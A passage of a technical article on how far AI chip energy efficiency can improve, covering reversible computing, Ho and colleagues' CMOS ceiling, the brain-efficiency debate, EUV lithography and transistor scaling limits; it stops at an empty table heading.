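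### The price of slower chips

Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that a reversible chip running at half speed uses a quarter of the power, because it does half as many operations and each takes half the energy. Two such chips do the work of one at full speed with half the electricity, but the owner has to buy both.

Suppose that a certain amount of work at full speed costs H for hardware and E for electricity. Running s times slower takes s times as many chips and 1/s of the energy, so the total is

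cost = s × H + E / s

The total cost is lowest at s = √(E/H), so slowing down saves money only if electricity costs more than hardware. For the H100 in 2023, electricity cost a tenth as much as the chip, and doing the same work at half speed would have cost $61,500 instead of $33,000. Even for a B200 priced at its manufacturing cost of $6,400, with $4,400 of electricity, running at half speed would raise the total from $10,800 to $15,000.

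But this overstates the penalty, because it duplicates the whole chip when only the logic has to slow down. Doubling the B200's processor dies would add less than $1,000 to the manufacturing cost, plus some packaging. Halving the electricity would save up to $2,200, though probably less because memory uses some of the power. A reversible AI chip might therefore be economical to make, but whether buyers gained would depend on what the seller charged for the extra silicon.

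Lower heat is also useful because cooling limits how tightly manufacturers can pack working transistors. Frank and Edwards modelled future manufacturing processes and found that adiabatic switching could improve efficiency about 400-fold over conventional circuits at the same low voltage, or about 100-fold over the best conventional alternative. These estimates do not yet include the extra circuitry that reversible designs need, and they apply to dies that give off about 0.01 watts, tens of thousands of times less than those in an AI chip. An adiabatic circuit's power grows with the square of its speed, while a conventional circuit's power grows in proportion to its speed, so the adiabatic advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of the power. By this rule, the 400-fold improvement would shrink to roughly fourfold at 100 watts per die.

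### What engineers have built

Simple forms of energy recovery already work in ordinary chips. AMD has used a resonant clock circuit in some processors since 2012, and Demaine and colleagues put the saving at 24 percent. A clock signal alternates predictably, so the circuit can recover its charge without reversible logic. *Resonant Energy Recycling SRAM Architecture* (2020) reports that a similar technique cut the memory power of a test chip by 20 to 30 percent at speeds of 200 megahertz to 1 gigahertz, and took up 2 percent more area.

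Michael Frank, who worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s, later led an effort at Sandia National Laboratories to recover nearly all of the energy. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes simulations of a simple circuit that lost as little as 2 × 10^-18 joules per device per cycle, compared with more than 10^-14 for a conventional design. This 5,000-fold gain was simulated for a 350-nanometre process, which is decades behind the leading edge. Sandia also designed a resonator to recover over 99.9 percent of the signal energy, and made a test chip with a 720-stage shift register, a circuit that passes bits along a line. The article gives no energy measurements from this chip, which was still being tested.

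Frank has since moved to Vaire, which measured energy recovery on its Ice River chip in August 2025. The chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank called it the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the same silicon.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip, made on a 22-nanometre process, ran at 500 megahertz with a "recovery factor" of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor, R, as the energy in the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. The share of energy recovered is therefore 1 − 1/R, which is 44 percent for the capacitors and 29 percent for the adder. Simulations had predicted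 50 percent.

The adder result is the more relevant one for computing, and it is far below the hundredfold gains in the models. The comparison was with a standard abrupt power supply, not with the best commercial adder. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised to concentrate on the resonator. If a 29 percent saving applied to all the electricity in the H100 example, the cost per operation would fall by less than 3 percent, and a 3 percent rise in the chip's price would cancel that reduction.

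Progress since then has been mostly in design tools. Vaire's engineers laid out Ice River partly by hand, because chip designers have little software for reversible circuits. Thornton's RENESIS, released in August 2026, converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible adiabatic one and minimises its energy use. Thornton expects the technique to suit highly repetitive work, including the arithmetic in accelerators, rather than general-purpose computing.

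Vaire intends its second chip to compete with conventional designs on speed, power and area, and plans a commercial product for 2027 or 2028. The news on its website up to September 2026 includes no results from a second chip.

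## How efficient conventional chips can become

Almost every AI chip on sale turns the energy of each signal into heat after the signal is used. In 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy a conventional chip of this kind could use for one FLOP with 4-bit numbers. Operations on numbers with fewer bits use less energy, so the choice of 4-bit numbers makes the estimate optimistic.

In their model, the chip spends energy on switching transistors and on charging the wires between them:

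energy per FLOP = (N × Q) + (N × C × L × V²)

N is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, and Q is the energy each uses. Each switching transistor charges one wire, of length L and capacitance C per metre, to the supply voltage V. Charging and then discharging the wire turns C × L × V² of energy into heat.

Shrinking a chip saves less energy in its wires than in its transistors. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a metre of wire has nearly the same capacitance however thin it is, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. Magen and colleagues found in 2004 that wires accounted for about half of the power a microprocessor used to change signals, and Ho and colleagues think the share has grown since. By their figures, sending one bit across a whole chip takes about 600 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), four times as much as an operation on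 16-bit numbers.

### The range for each quantity

Nobody knows how far engineers can improve any of these quantities, so the model uses a range for each. Each midpoint below is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest values, which is the square root of their product.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
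| Switches (and wires) per FLOP, N | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

The model sets the energy per switch at roughly 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit so that switching is reliable. Earlier papers estimated between 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 joules, and the model uses a slightly wider range.

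Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from the 4-bit multiplier of 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 because designers can usually save a few transistors by planning a circuit as a whole. The lower figure of 30 reflects that only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical chip switch in a given clock tick. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that all of them switch and adds ten times as much circuitry for control. The H100 has an overhead of this size. It has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per tick, while a 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as the multiplier needs.

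The capacitance of a metre of wire has hardly changed since 2007, and the industry's roadmap projects no improvement for another 15 years. Silicon dioxide, the standard insulator between wires, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1, so better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of about four at most. Thinner wires or wider spacing would also reduce it, but thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly, and wider spacing makes the chip bigger. Ho and colleagues nevertheless allow for a tenfold improvement, which they call optimistic.

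The estimates of wire length are based on transistor size. In the H100, the length of wire per transistor seems to be about five times the spacing of the transistors' gates. In the roadmap, this spacing falls from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which at the same ratio would give about 190 nanometres of wire per transistor. The lower estimate assumes gates as narrow as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, 0.5 nanometres.

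### Why the voltage cannot fall far

Voltage has the largest effect on the energy lost in the wires, because the loss is proportional to the voltage squared. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. At 0.5 volts the wires would lose about half as much energy as they do now, and at 0.2 volts about a twelfth as much.

At room temperature, lowering a transistor's gate voltage by 60 millivolts reduces its current by a factor of ten at best, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through. In theory, a circuit can still work at a supply voltage of 36 millivolts (2 ln 2 × kT/e, where e is the charge of an electron). But an "on" transistor then carries only about four times the current of an "off" one (10^(36/60) ≈ 4), and Ho and colleagues expect that the error correction needed in a complex chip would cancel the energy savings.

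Lowering the voltage stops saving energy well before that point. A circuit at low voltage is slow, so its transistors leak for longer during each operation. Zhai and colleagues found that a 16-bit multiplier used the least energy at around 0.2 volts. A 2022 review by Datta and colleagues argued that circuits need at least 0.5 volts in practice, with 0.2 volts to keep leakage down and another 0.3 to drive enough current. The model's range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts covers both results and the roadmap's projection of 0.6.

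The model has no term for leakage itself. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older type would leak 520 watts, almost the H100's entire power budget, but that the same number of FinFETs, whose gate wraps around three sides of the channel, would leak about 0.01 watts. This justifies leaving leakage out at ordinary voltages, but is a weaker justification near 0.1 volts, where the model's most efficient chips operate. The paper lists low-voltage leakage as something later work should model properly. The model also leaves out the energy of reading numbers from separate memory chips, so a complete system would be less efficient than its arithmetic circuits.

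### From the midpoints to the published estimate

With every quantity at its midpoint, the two terms come out almost equal:

transistors: 300 × 1.73 × 10^-19 = 5.2 × 10^-17 J

wires: 300 × 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 0.06 = 5.5 × 10^-17 J

The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 joules per FLOP, or 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The published estimate is about half that, 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each quantity at random from its range, then took the geometric mean of the results. This gives a lower efficiency than the midpoint calculation because the total energy is the sum of what the transistors and wires use. If the wires use ten times more energy than at the midpoint, the total rises 5.7-fold, but if they use ten times less, it falls only 1.9-fold because the transistors still use as much as before. The geometric mean of these two cases is 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP/J,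 close to the published figure. The simulation also varies capacitance, wire length and voltage together, which spreads the results further.

The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so roughly two thirds of the simulated ceilings lie between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

### The 207-fold headroom, and what it is now

The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J on 16-bit numbers. To compare it with a 4-bit ceiling, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy per operation is proportional to the square of the number of bits. The simplest multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so 4-bit numbers require 16 one-bit products and 16-bit numbers require 256, which is 16 times as many. Dividing the ceiling by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues summarize this as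 even odds that efficiency stops improving before a gain of about 200-fold, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000.

Chips now do 4-bit arithmetic directly, so the conversion is no longer necessary. NVIDIA lists 3.5 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but does not list the chip's power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts, up from 1,800, and Hashrate Index lists the two as alternative power settings. At these power levels, Rubin performs between 1.5 × 10^13 and 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves 240- to 310-fold headroom. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips implies 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J and 340-fold headroom, but this includes the whole site's power.

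The estimate for a rival chip, AMD's MI455X, is similar. AMD rates the chip, launched in July 2026, at 4 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second. AMD has not disclosed its power draw, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts, which would make its efficiency at most 2 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

Nvidia also advertises a speed of 5 × 10^16 operations per second for Rubin, which would reduce the headroom to about 220-fold at 2,300 watts. That speed includes multiplications that Rubin skips through sparsity, a feature that ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes. The model counts the energy of operations that a chip performs, so the lower speed is the right comparison.

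It may seem odd that the headroom is larger than in 2023 although chips have improved. The explanation is the square rule. It credited the H100 with a 16-fold gain from moving to 4 bits, and real chips gain about half that:

| Change in number format | Square rule | Rubin | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to 8-bit | 4× | 4.4× | 4× |
| 8-bit to 4-bit | 4× | 2× | 2× |
| 16-bit to 4-bit | 16× | 8.75× | 8× |

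Both chips match the rule down to 8 bits but fall behind it at lower precision. A likely reason is that the multiplier shrinks with the square of the number of bits, while the energy for moving a number shrinks only in proportion to its bits and control circuitry hardly shrinks at all. At low precision, most of the energy therefore goes to data movement and control. But speed is an imperfect guide to energy here, because designers also decide how much silicon each format gets. At 16 bits, where the comparison with 2023 is like for like, Rubin's headroom is 130- to 170-fold, compared with 207-fold for the H100.

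Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes efficiency as doubling about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year. At that pace, a 240- to 310-fold gain would take 16 or 17 years. If the true ceiling is five times higher or lower, chips would reach it about five years later or earlier.

The pace of improvement is in doubt, however. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 5 to 12 percent a year since 2022. At 4 bits, it is five to seven times as efficient, a gain of more than 50 percent a year, but the H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode and processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. Most of the recent progress has come from better arithmetic on small numbers, and number formats can't keep getting smaller.

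The efficiency limit leaves a lot of room for computation to get cheaper. A chip that performed 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule would use about 10^-22 dollars of electricity per operation, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operation on an H100 cost 2,000 times as much in 2023, including the cost of the chip. Energy would not prevent large training runs either. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the efficiency limit, given as much energy as the whole world consumed in 2021, could perform 10^35 FLOP in a year, about ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

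### A tenfold limit instead of a 200-fold one

In their 2023 talk, Michael Frank and Edwards gave a much lower estimate, that conventional CMOS can become only about ten times more efficient before it reaches its limit. Frank's work on reversible chips assumes that conventional chips have little room left to improve.

They measure the energy of switching one logic node, which is the output of a logic gate together with its wiring and the gates it drives. Their figures imply that this energy was about 490 attojoules in 2022 (1 attojoule is 10^-18 joules) and will fall to 240 by the end of the industry's roadmap in the 2030s. Lowering the voltage to 0.245 volts would reduce it by another factor of six, to 40 attojoules. At that voltage, each channel inside a transistor would hold only about 27 kT of energy (0.11 attojoules), and random thermal motion would start to cause errors. The node would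 use about 360 times as much energy as a channel, because a transistor can contain several channels, a gate contains at least two transistors, and the wires and other loads multiply the energy by another 30 to 40.

Ho and colleagues measure energy per FLOP, which also depends on how many nodes an operation has to switch, so a chip can become more efficient by switching fewer. In an example from Frank and Edwards, the 2022 supercomputer Frontier did about 42,000 times as much arithmetic per joule as ASCI Red did in 1997. They attribute a factor of 200 to better devices and a factor of 208 to better architecture. FLOP/J could therefore improve more than tenfold even if devices are limited to a tenfold improvement.

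The difference in units doesn't account for most of the gap. Ho and colleagues' headroom can also be split into fewer switches per operation and less energy per switch, using their numbers for the H100. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip uses about 4.8 × 10^-17 joules per switch and needs about 930 switches for the equivalent of one 4-bit operation. At the midpoints of their model, it would use 3.6 × 10^-19 joules per switch and need 300 switches. The number of switches therefore falls by a factor of three, and the energy per switch by a factor of 130. (The product is 400 rather than 200 because it uses midpoints instead of the simulation.) Frank and Edwards allow the energy per switch to fall by a factor of about 12 at most.

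The two estimates disagree on how little energy a switch can use because they assume the chip has to move different amounts of charge. Their voltages agree, since 0.245 volts is both the midpoint of one model and the voltage in the other. Frank and Edwards take the size of transistors and wires from a roadmap that expects little shrinking after the early 2030s. Ho and colleagues allow wires to become several times shorter and their capacitance to improve threefold, with the size of a silicon crystal's repeating unit as the outer limit. The tenfold figure describes where the industry's present plans lead, while the 200-fold figure describes what might be possible if transistors kept shrinking far beyond those plans.

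A rough hybrid estimate falls in between. At about five transistors per gate, 300 transistor switches correspond to 60 logic nodes. If each node uses 40 attojoules, a 4-bit operation would take 2.4 × 10^-15 joules. That is 4 × 10^14 FLOP/J, or 20 to 30 times Rubin's efficiency. If wires stop getting shorter, this is a better estimate of the remaining possible improvement than 200-fold.

### The brain as a check

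The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and in a 2020 report Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match its performance. By these figures, the brain's efficiency is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, about three times Rubin's at 4 bits and a hundredth of Ho and colleagues' ceiling, so it doesn't contradict the ceiling.

Comparison with the human brain can't confirm the estimated ceiling for 4-bit chips, because the brain's operation count depends on what counts as an operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. The low end counts only the signals that cross synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Higher estimates also count processing in a cell's branches and slower chemical signals. At 10^17 operations per second, the brain would perform 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, slightly above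 the estimated ceiling.

Frank and Edwards divided the brain's 20 watts by 7 × 10^14 synapse firings a second and got 29 femtojoules per firing. This is about where they expect the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic on conventional chips to be, and they wondered whether the match was a coincidence. Their comparison rests on very rough counts, but it can be tested. Rubin already uses only 100 to 130 femtojoules per 8-bit operation, so another four- or fivefold improvement would bring conventional chips to the supposed limit.

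People have long argued over the same comparison in debates about AI risk. According to Jacob Cannell, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI threatens human survival, claimed in 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell disagrees, and his essay *Brain Efficiency*, on the forum LessWrong, puts the distance at roughly one order of magnitude. If the brain is as inefficient as Yudkowsky claimed, hardware could improve about a millionfold after AI reaches human level, and an AI that designed its own chips might gain much of that quickly. If the brain is near the limit, AI would use up most of the possible improvement just to match it.

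### Cannell's argument about wires

Cannell starts from the energy needed to signal a bit reliably. The error rate is about 1 percent at 0.1 electronvolts, and reliable signalling takes around 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. Cannell then treats a wire as a row of segments one nanometre long, roughly the size of an electron's quantum wave at that energy, and assumes that a bit uses around 1 electronvolt to cross each segment. The total is about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which agrees with measurements of real wires.

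If an average stretch of the brain's axons and dendrites carries 10 bits per second, the rule gives a total of about 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. Cannell treats each synapse as an analog multiplier that represents a value by the number of charged particles crossing it. That number varies randomly, so 8 bits of precision takes around 100,000 particles. By this calculation, the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watts. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts, which puts it about one order of magnitude from the limit.

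The wire rule is a reasonable description of existing wires, but its agreement with measurements does not show that physics imposes it. Ordinary capacitance explains the measurements equally well. At 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre and 1 volt, storing charge on a wire takes 100 femtojoules per millimetre. The two explanations differ at lower voltages. At 0.1 volts, Cannell expects 10 femtojoules per millimetre, including complex error correction, while the capacitor formula gives 1.

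### The reply, and what remains in dispute

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a response on the same forum, disputes each step of the argument. Even for a reliable bit, a machine has to dissipate only kT ln 2 on erasure and can in principle recover the rest of the energy. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive full of data can drift through space without using any energy. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analog. At the Landauer limit of about 0.02 electronvolts per bit, the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog method.

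On these points of physics the reply is right, and Cannell mostly does not contest them. In the discussion below the post, Cannell says the argument was always about conventional machines, which discard the energy of their signals as brains do, and agrees that it would be better to write "limits for conventional computation". Putting the estimates side by side shows how much depends on those words:

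| Case | Energy per 8-bit operation | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing two 8-bit inputs at the Landauer limit | 5 × 10^-20 J | 400,000 times less |
| Ho and colleagues' ceiling, scaled to 8 bits | 9 × 10^-16 J | 24 times less |
| Cannell's analog synapse | 10^-15 J | 20 times less |
| Brain, at 10^15 operations per second and 20 watts | 2 × 10^-14 J | – |
| Nvidia's Rubin | 1.0–1.3 × 10^-13 J | 5 to 7 times more |

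The brain is 5.6 orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, close to Yudkowsky's figure of six, and about 1.3 orders of magnitude from a conventional machine, close to Cannell's figure of one. Cannell's estimate for an analog synapse and Ho and colleagues' estimate for a digital chip are also almost identical, although they rest on different reasoning.

The two sides still disagree partly about what future engineering can achieve. Cannell argues that optical signals are too bulky for the short connections on a chip, because light has a wavelength about a thousand times that of an electron, and that superconducting wires are impractical. The reply points out that some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that today's difficulties can't rule out a method nobody has invented yet. One commenter added that an AI would not need better physics if it could get more chips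 made. Cannell answered that this takes time and money, and that the claim was only about how fast an AI could improve on existing kinds of hardware.

The other part is what to count as a useful operation, which thermodynamics doesn't settle. In Cannell's analog model, each bit of precision removed cuts the required number of particles about fourfold. Measurements of synapses suggest an average precision closer to 5 bits than 8. If every synapse worked at 5 bits, its minimum energy would be 64 times lower, and the brain would use about 1,300 times the minimum instead of 20 times. *Brain Efficiency* addresses this objection by arguing that the few high-precision synapses account for most of the energy. Counting more operations makes the brain look more efficient. At 10^17 operations a second, each would take 2 × 10^-16 joules, a quarter of the minimum for an 8-bit operation on a conventional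 chip. The brain would then either be doing something simpler than 8-bit multiplication or already be outperforming the best conventional chip the model allows.

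## How small transistors can be made

Estimates of how much more efficient conventional chips can become range from about tenfold to 200-fold, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how transistors and wires will shrink. Shrinking could stop because manufacturers can't print finer patterns at a reasonable cost, or because a smaller transistor would no longer work as a switch. The transistor is the tighter limit at present, since chipmakers can already print lines much closer together than they place transistor gates.

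### Printing with light

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. A machine called a scanner shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The scanner projects a reduced image of the pattern onto a wafer, the disc of silicon that will become many chips. The light changes a coating on the wafer called the resist. A solvent then removes part of the resist, and etching cuts the pattern into the material underneath.

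For the finest layers, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines. A short rule gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture is the sine of the steepest angle at which the optics can send light to the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as how the light strikes the mask. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1.

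That limit comes from interference. Two beams that reach the wafer from opposite sides, each at an angle θ, produce bright lines spaced wavelength / (2 × sin θ) apart. Since sin θ can't exceed the numerical aperture, the pitch is at least wavelength / (2 × aperture). The half-pitch is therefore at least 0.25 × wavelength / aperture, which makes the minimum k1 0.25.

Real machines come fairly close to the physical limit on resolution. Environmental Expert's *Model TWINSCAN NXE* lists a resolution of 13 nanometres at an aperture of 0.33, and ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* lists 8 nanometres at 0.55. Both figures correspond to a k1 of about 0.32.

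| Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.32 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 13.1 nm | 10.2 nm | Standard for advanced chips |
| 0.55 | 7.9 nm | 6.1 nm | In production at Intel |
| 0.75 | 5.8 nm | 4.5 nm | Proposed for the later 2030s |

EUV light has to travel in a vacuum, where the numerical aperture can't exceed 1. This means a scanner using 13.5-nanometre light can't print a half-pitch below 3.4 nanometres in one exposure.

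Chipmakers can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by exposing a layer more than once. They print every second line, then print the remaining lines in the gaps. The industry already does this. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) describes a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec in which the finest wires at the current N2 generation have a pitch of about 21 nanometres, while a single exposure at a numerical aperture of 0.33 can't go below 26. But each extra exposure costs money, takes time and can introduce defects.

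### Too few photons

Light arrives as photons, and the number that land varies randomly from one spot to the next. The resolution rule doesn't account for this variation because it is based on light as a smooth wave. Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, lists the variation and imperfections in the resist among the obstacles to shrinking transistors further.

ASML quotes the speed of its 0.55 machine at a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre. Each 13.5-nanometre photon carries 1.5 × 10^-17 joules, so this dose is about 34 photons per square nanometre. A square 8 nanometres wide then receives about 2,200 photons on average, with a typical variation of √2,200 ≈ 47, or 2 percent. Only absorbed photons change the resist. If it absorbs a fifth of them, the variation in the number absorbed is about 5 percent.

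A variation of 5 percent would be harmless in a single feature, but a chip has roughly 10^11 features, so a few will be six and a half standard deviations from the average and absorb about 30 percent too much or too little light. A line may then break or merge with its neighbour. The molecules in the resist are also unevenly spread, which makes these defects more likely.

More light reduces the variation, but halving the variation takes four times as much light. As Cutress explains, the scanner must then spend longer on each part of the wafer, so it prints fewer wafers per hour and each wafer costs more.

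### When a sharper machine pays

A 0.55 machine, which the industry calls High-NA, costs close to $380 million, two to three times as much as a 0.33 machine. Cutress cites IBM research that found one 0.55 exposure costs about two and a half times as much as a 0.33 exposure, so it costs more than two of the older exposures but less than three. Intel has found that one 0.55 exposure can replace three older ones, according to Malik in *The Future Of EUV*. By IBM's ratio, that saves a sixth of the exposure cost, and Intel also saves the processing steps between exposures. SemiAnalysis expects 0.55 machines to become cheaper for most layers around 2030.

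These machines are a problem for large AI chips because the new optics halve the area that the scanner can expose at once, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so a chipmaker would have to print each layer made with these machines in two halves that join exactly, or the designer would have to divide the chip into smaller dies. ASML and TSMC hope to remove this restriction with masks twice as long. They plan a pilot line by 2031 and use in production by 2033, according to their joint announcement (ASML, 2026).

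### Who uses the 0.55 machines

As of late 2026, Intel is the only company using these machines to mass-produce logic chips for sale. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses them for selected layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors. Intel can print the same layers at the same yield with 0.33 NA machines, so its 18A process doesn't depend on the new ones. Cutress sees this as practice for later processes that will depend on them.

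By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA (0.55) EUV machines, including wafers for testing and research, according to ASML (2026). That is about three quarters of all wafers exposed on such machines worldwide, according to Amir (2026).

Memory makers are the next likely users. SK Hynix has installed a High-NA EUV machine for development and intends to move it to mass production later (Christa, *SK Hynix Installs ASML's High-NA EUV Scanner As the First Memory Manufacturer*). Samsung plans to make memory chips in volume with the technology by 2028 (Samsung and ASML joint announcement, 2026).

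TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI processors, intends to wait until 2030 to use High-NA EUV machines, so its AI chips won't benefit from the sharper optics before then. Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* reports that TSMC presented two new processes in spring 2026 and chose the existing machines for both. TSMC is waiting because of cost, not because the new machines don't work.

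### Bigger apertures or shorter wavelengths

ASML's proposed next step, Hyper-NA, keeps the 13.5-nanometre light and raises the aperture to 0.75 or more. Malik reports from ASML's 2026 conference talks that chipmakers will probably need it by the second half of the 2030s to keep printing the finest layers in one exposure. ASML can build it on the same platform as the 0.55 machines, but it will again cost more.

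A shorter wavelength would also sharpen the image. Light at 6.75 nanometres, half of today's wavelength, would give a half-pitch of 6.5 nanometres at an aperture of only 0.33. But each photon would carry twice the energy, so the same dose would contain half as many photons. Each feature would also have a quarter of the area, so it would receive an eighth as many photons as on a 0.33 machine today, making the random variation nearly three times as large. The 0.75 aperture reaches a slightly finer half-pitch without reducing the number of photons per square nanometre.

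A new wavelength would also require new light sources, optical materials, resists and processes. ASML notes that past changes of wavelength brought the largest advances in chip performance, so another change may eventually be worthwhile. Mask makers already use electron beams, which can draw finer patterns than light. But the beams write a pattern piece by piece, which is too slow for printing wafers in volume.

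### Why the transistor stops shrinking

The gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nanometres apart at the N2 generation. A 0.33 machine could print them at 26 nanometres and a 0.55 machine at 16, so lithography doesn't explain the wide spacing. The explanation is what has to fit between one gate and the next. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* breaks the distance down as follows:

gate pitch = gate length + contact width + 2 × spacer thickness

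The gate length is the distance current travels through the transistor's channel, under the gate. The contact is the metal plug that connects the transistor to the wiring, and the spacers insulate the contact from the gates on either side.

A transistor's contacts, spacers and channel can't shrink much further without making it slower or less energy-efficient. A contact with half the area has about twice the resistance, which slows the transistor. A thinner spacer increases the capacitance between the gate and the contact, so each switch uses more energy. When the channel is very short, the voltage at its far end starts to pull current through even when the gate is off. Chipmakers have reduced this leakage with FinFETs and now with nanosheets, whose gates surround the channel on all four sides.

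Engineers working on the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the main industry forecast, expected gate length to settle at around 12 nanometres for this reason. They also warned that no room would be left for the contacts, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. With a 12-nanometre gate, a pitch of 48 nanometres leaves 36 nanometres for the contact and spacers, and a pitch of 38 leaves 26.

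Twelve nanometres is an engineering limit, and physics sets a lower one. An electron can pass through a thin energy barrier even when it lacks the energy to climb over it, an effect called tunnelling. For a barrier of height E and length L, the probability is roughly

e^(-2κL), with κ = √(2mE) / ħ

where m is the effective mass of the electron in the material and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a silicon transistor with a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts and an effective mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron, κ is about 1.4 per nanometre. Heat alone carries a fraction e^(-E/kT) of electrons over the same barrier, about 2 in 10 million at room temperature.

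| Gate length | Fraction that tunnels | Compared with thermal leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 2 × 10^-15 | Negligible |
| 5 nm | 7 × 10^-7 | 4 times as much |
| 3 nm | 2 × 10^-4 | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.5 nm | about 1 in 4 | The transistor cannot switch off |

These figures are rough because a real barrier isn't rectangular and its height depends on the design. But they agree with the literature Epoch AI surveyed, including one paper that puts the shortest practical silicon gate at about 3 nanometres. They also make the most optimistic end of Ho and colleagues' range for wire length implausible for silicon, because it assumes gates only 0.5 nanometres long.

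Tunnelling also limits how thin the insulator between the gate and the channel can be. An ideal layer of silicon dioxide must be about 0.7 nanometres thick, and surface roughness adds at least 0.6, so the practical minimum is 1.3 nanometres. Chipmakers avoided this limit by switching to materials with a higher dielectric constant, which give the gate the same control over the channel through a thicker layer.

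In 2020 researchers built a FinFET whose fin was a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, about 0.6 nanometres thick. That is close to the thinnest fin possible, but a thin fin alone doesn't make a small transistor, because the contacts and spacers still take up room.

### What node names measure

Manufacturing processes, or nodes, still have names that look like lengths, though Dally called these names partly made up. TSMC's N2 stands for 2 nanometres, and A14 for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. The name once equalled the gate length, but according to SemiWiki it no longer corresponds directly to any physical feature. The slow fall in gate pitch that Ho and colleagues used, from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, comes from the 2022 edition of the IRDS.

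A newer roadmap from imec is similar. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the gate pitch and cell height of each generation. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, which are ready-made small circuits such as logic gates. Every cell in a library has the same height, so gate pitch multiplied by cell height is a common measure of the area that logic needs. The density in the last column is the inverse of this product.

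| Node and imec's date | Length in the name | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
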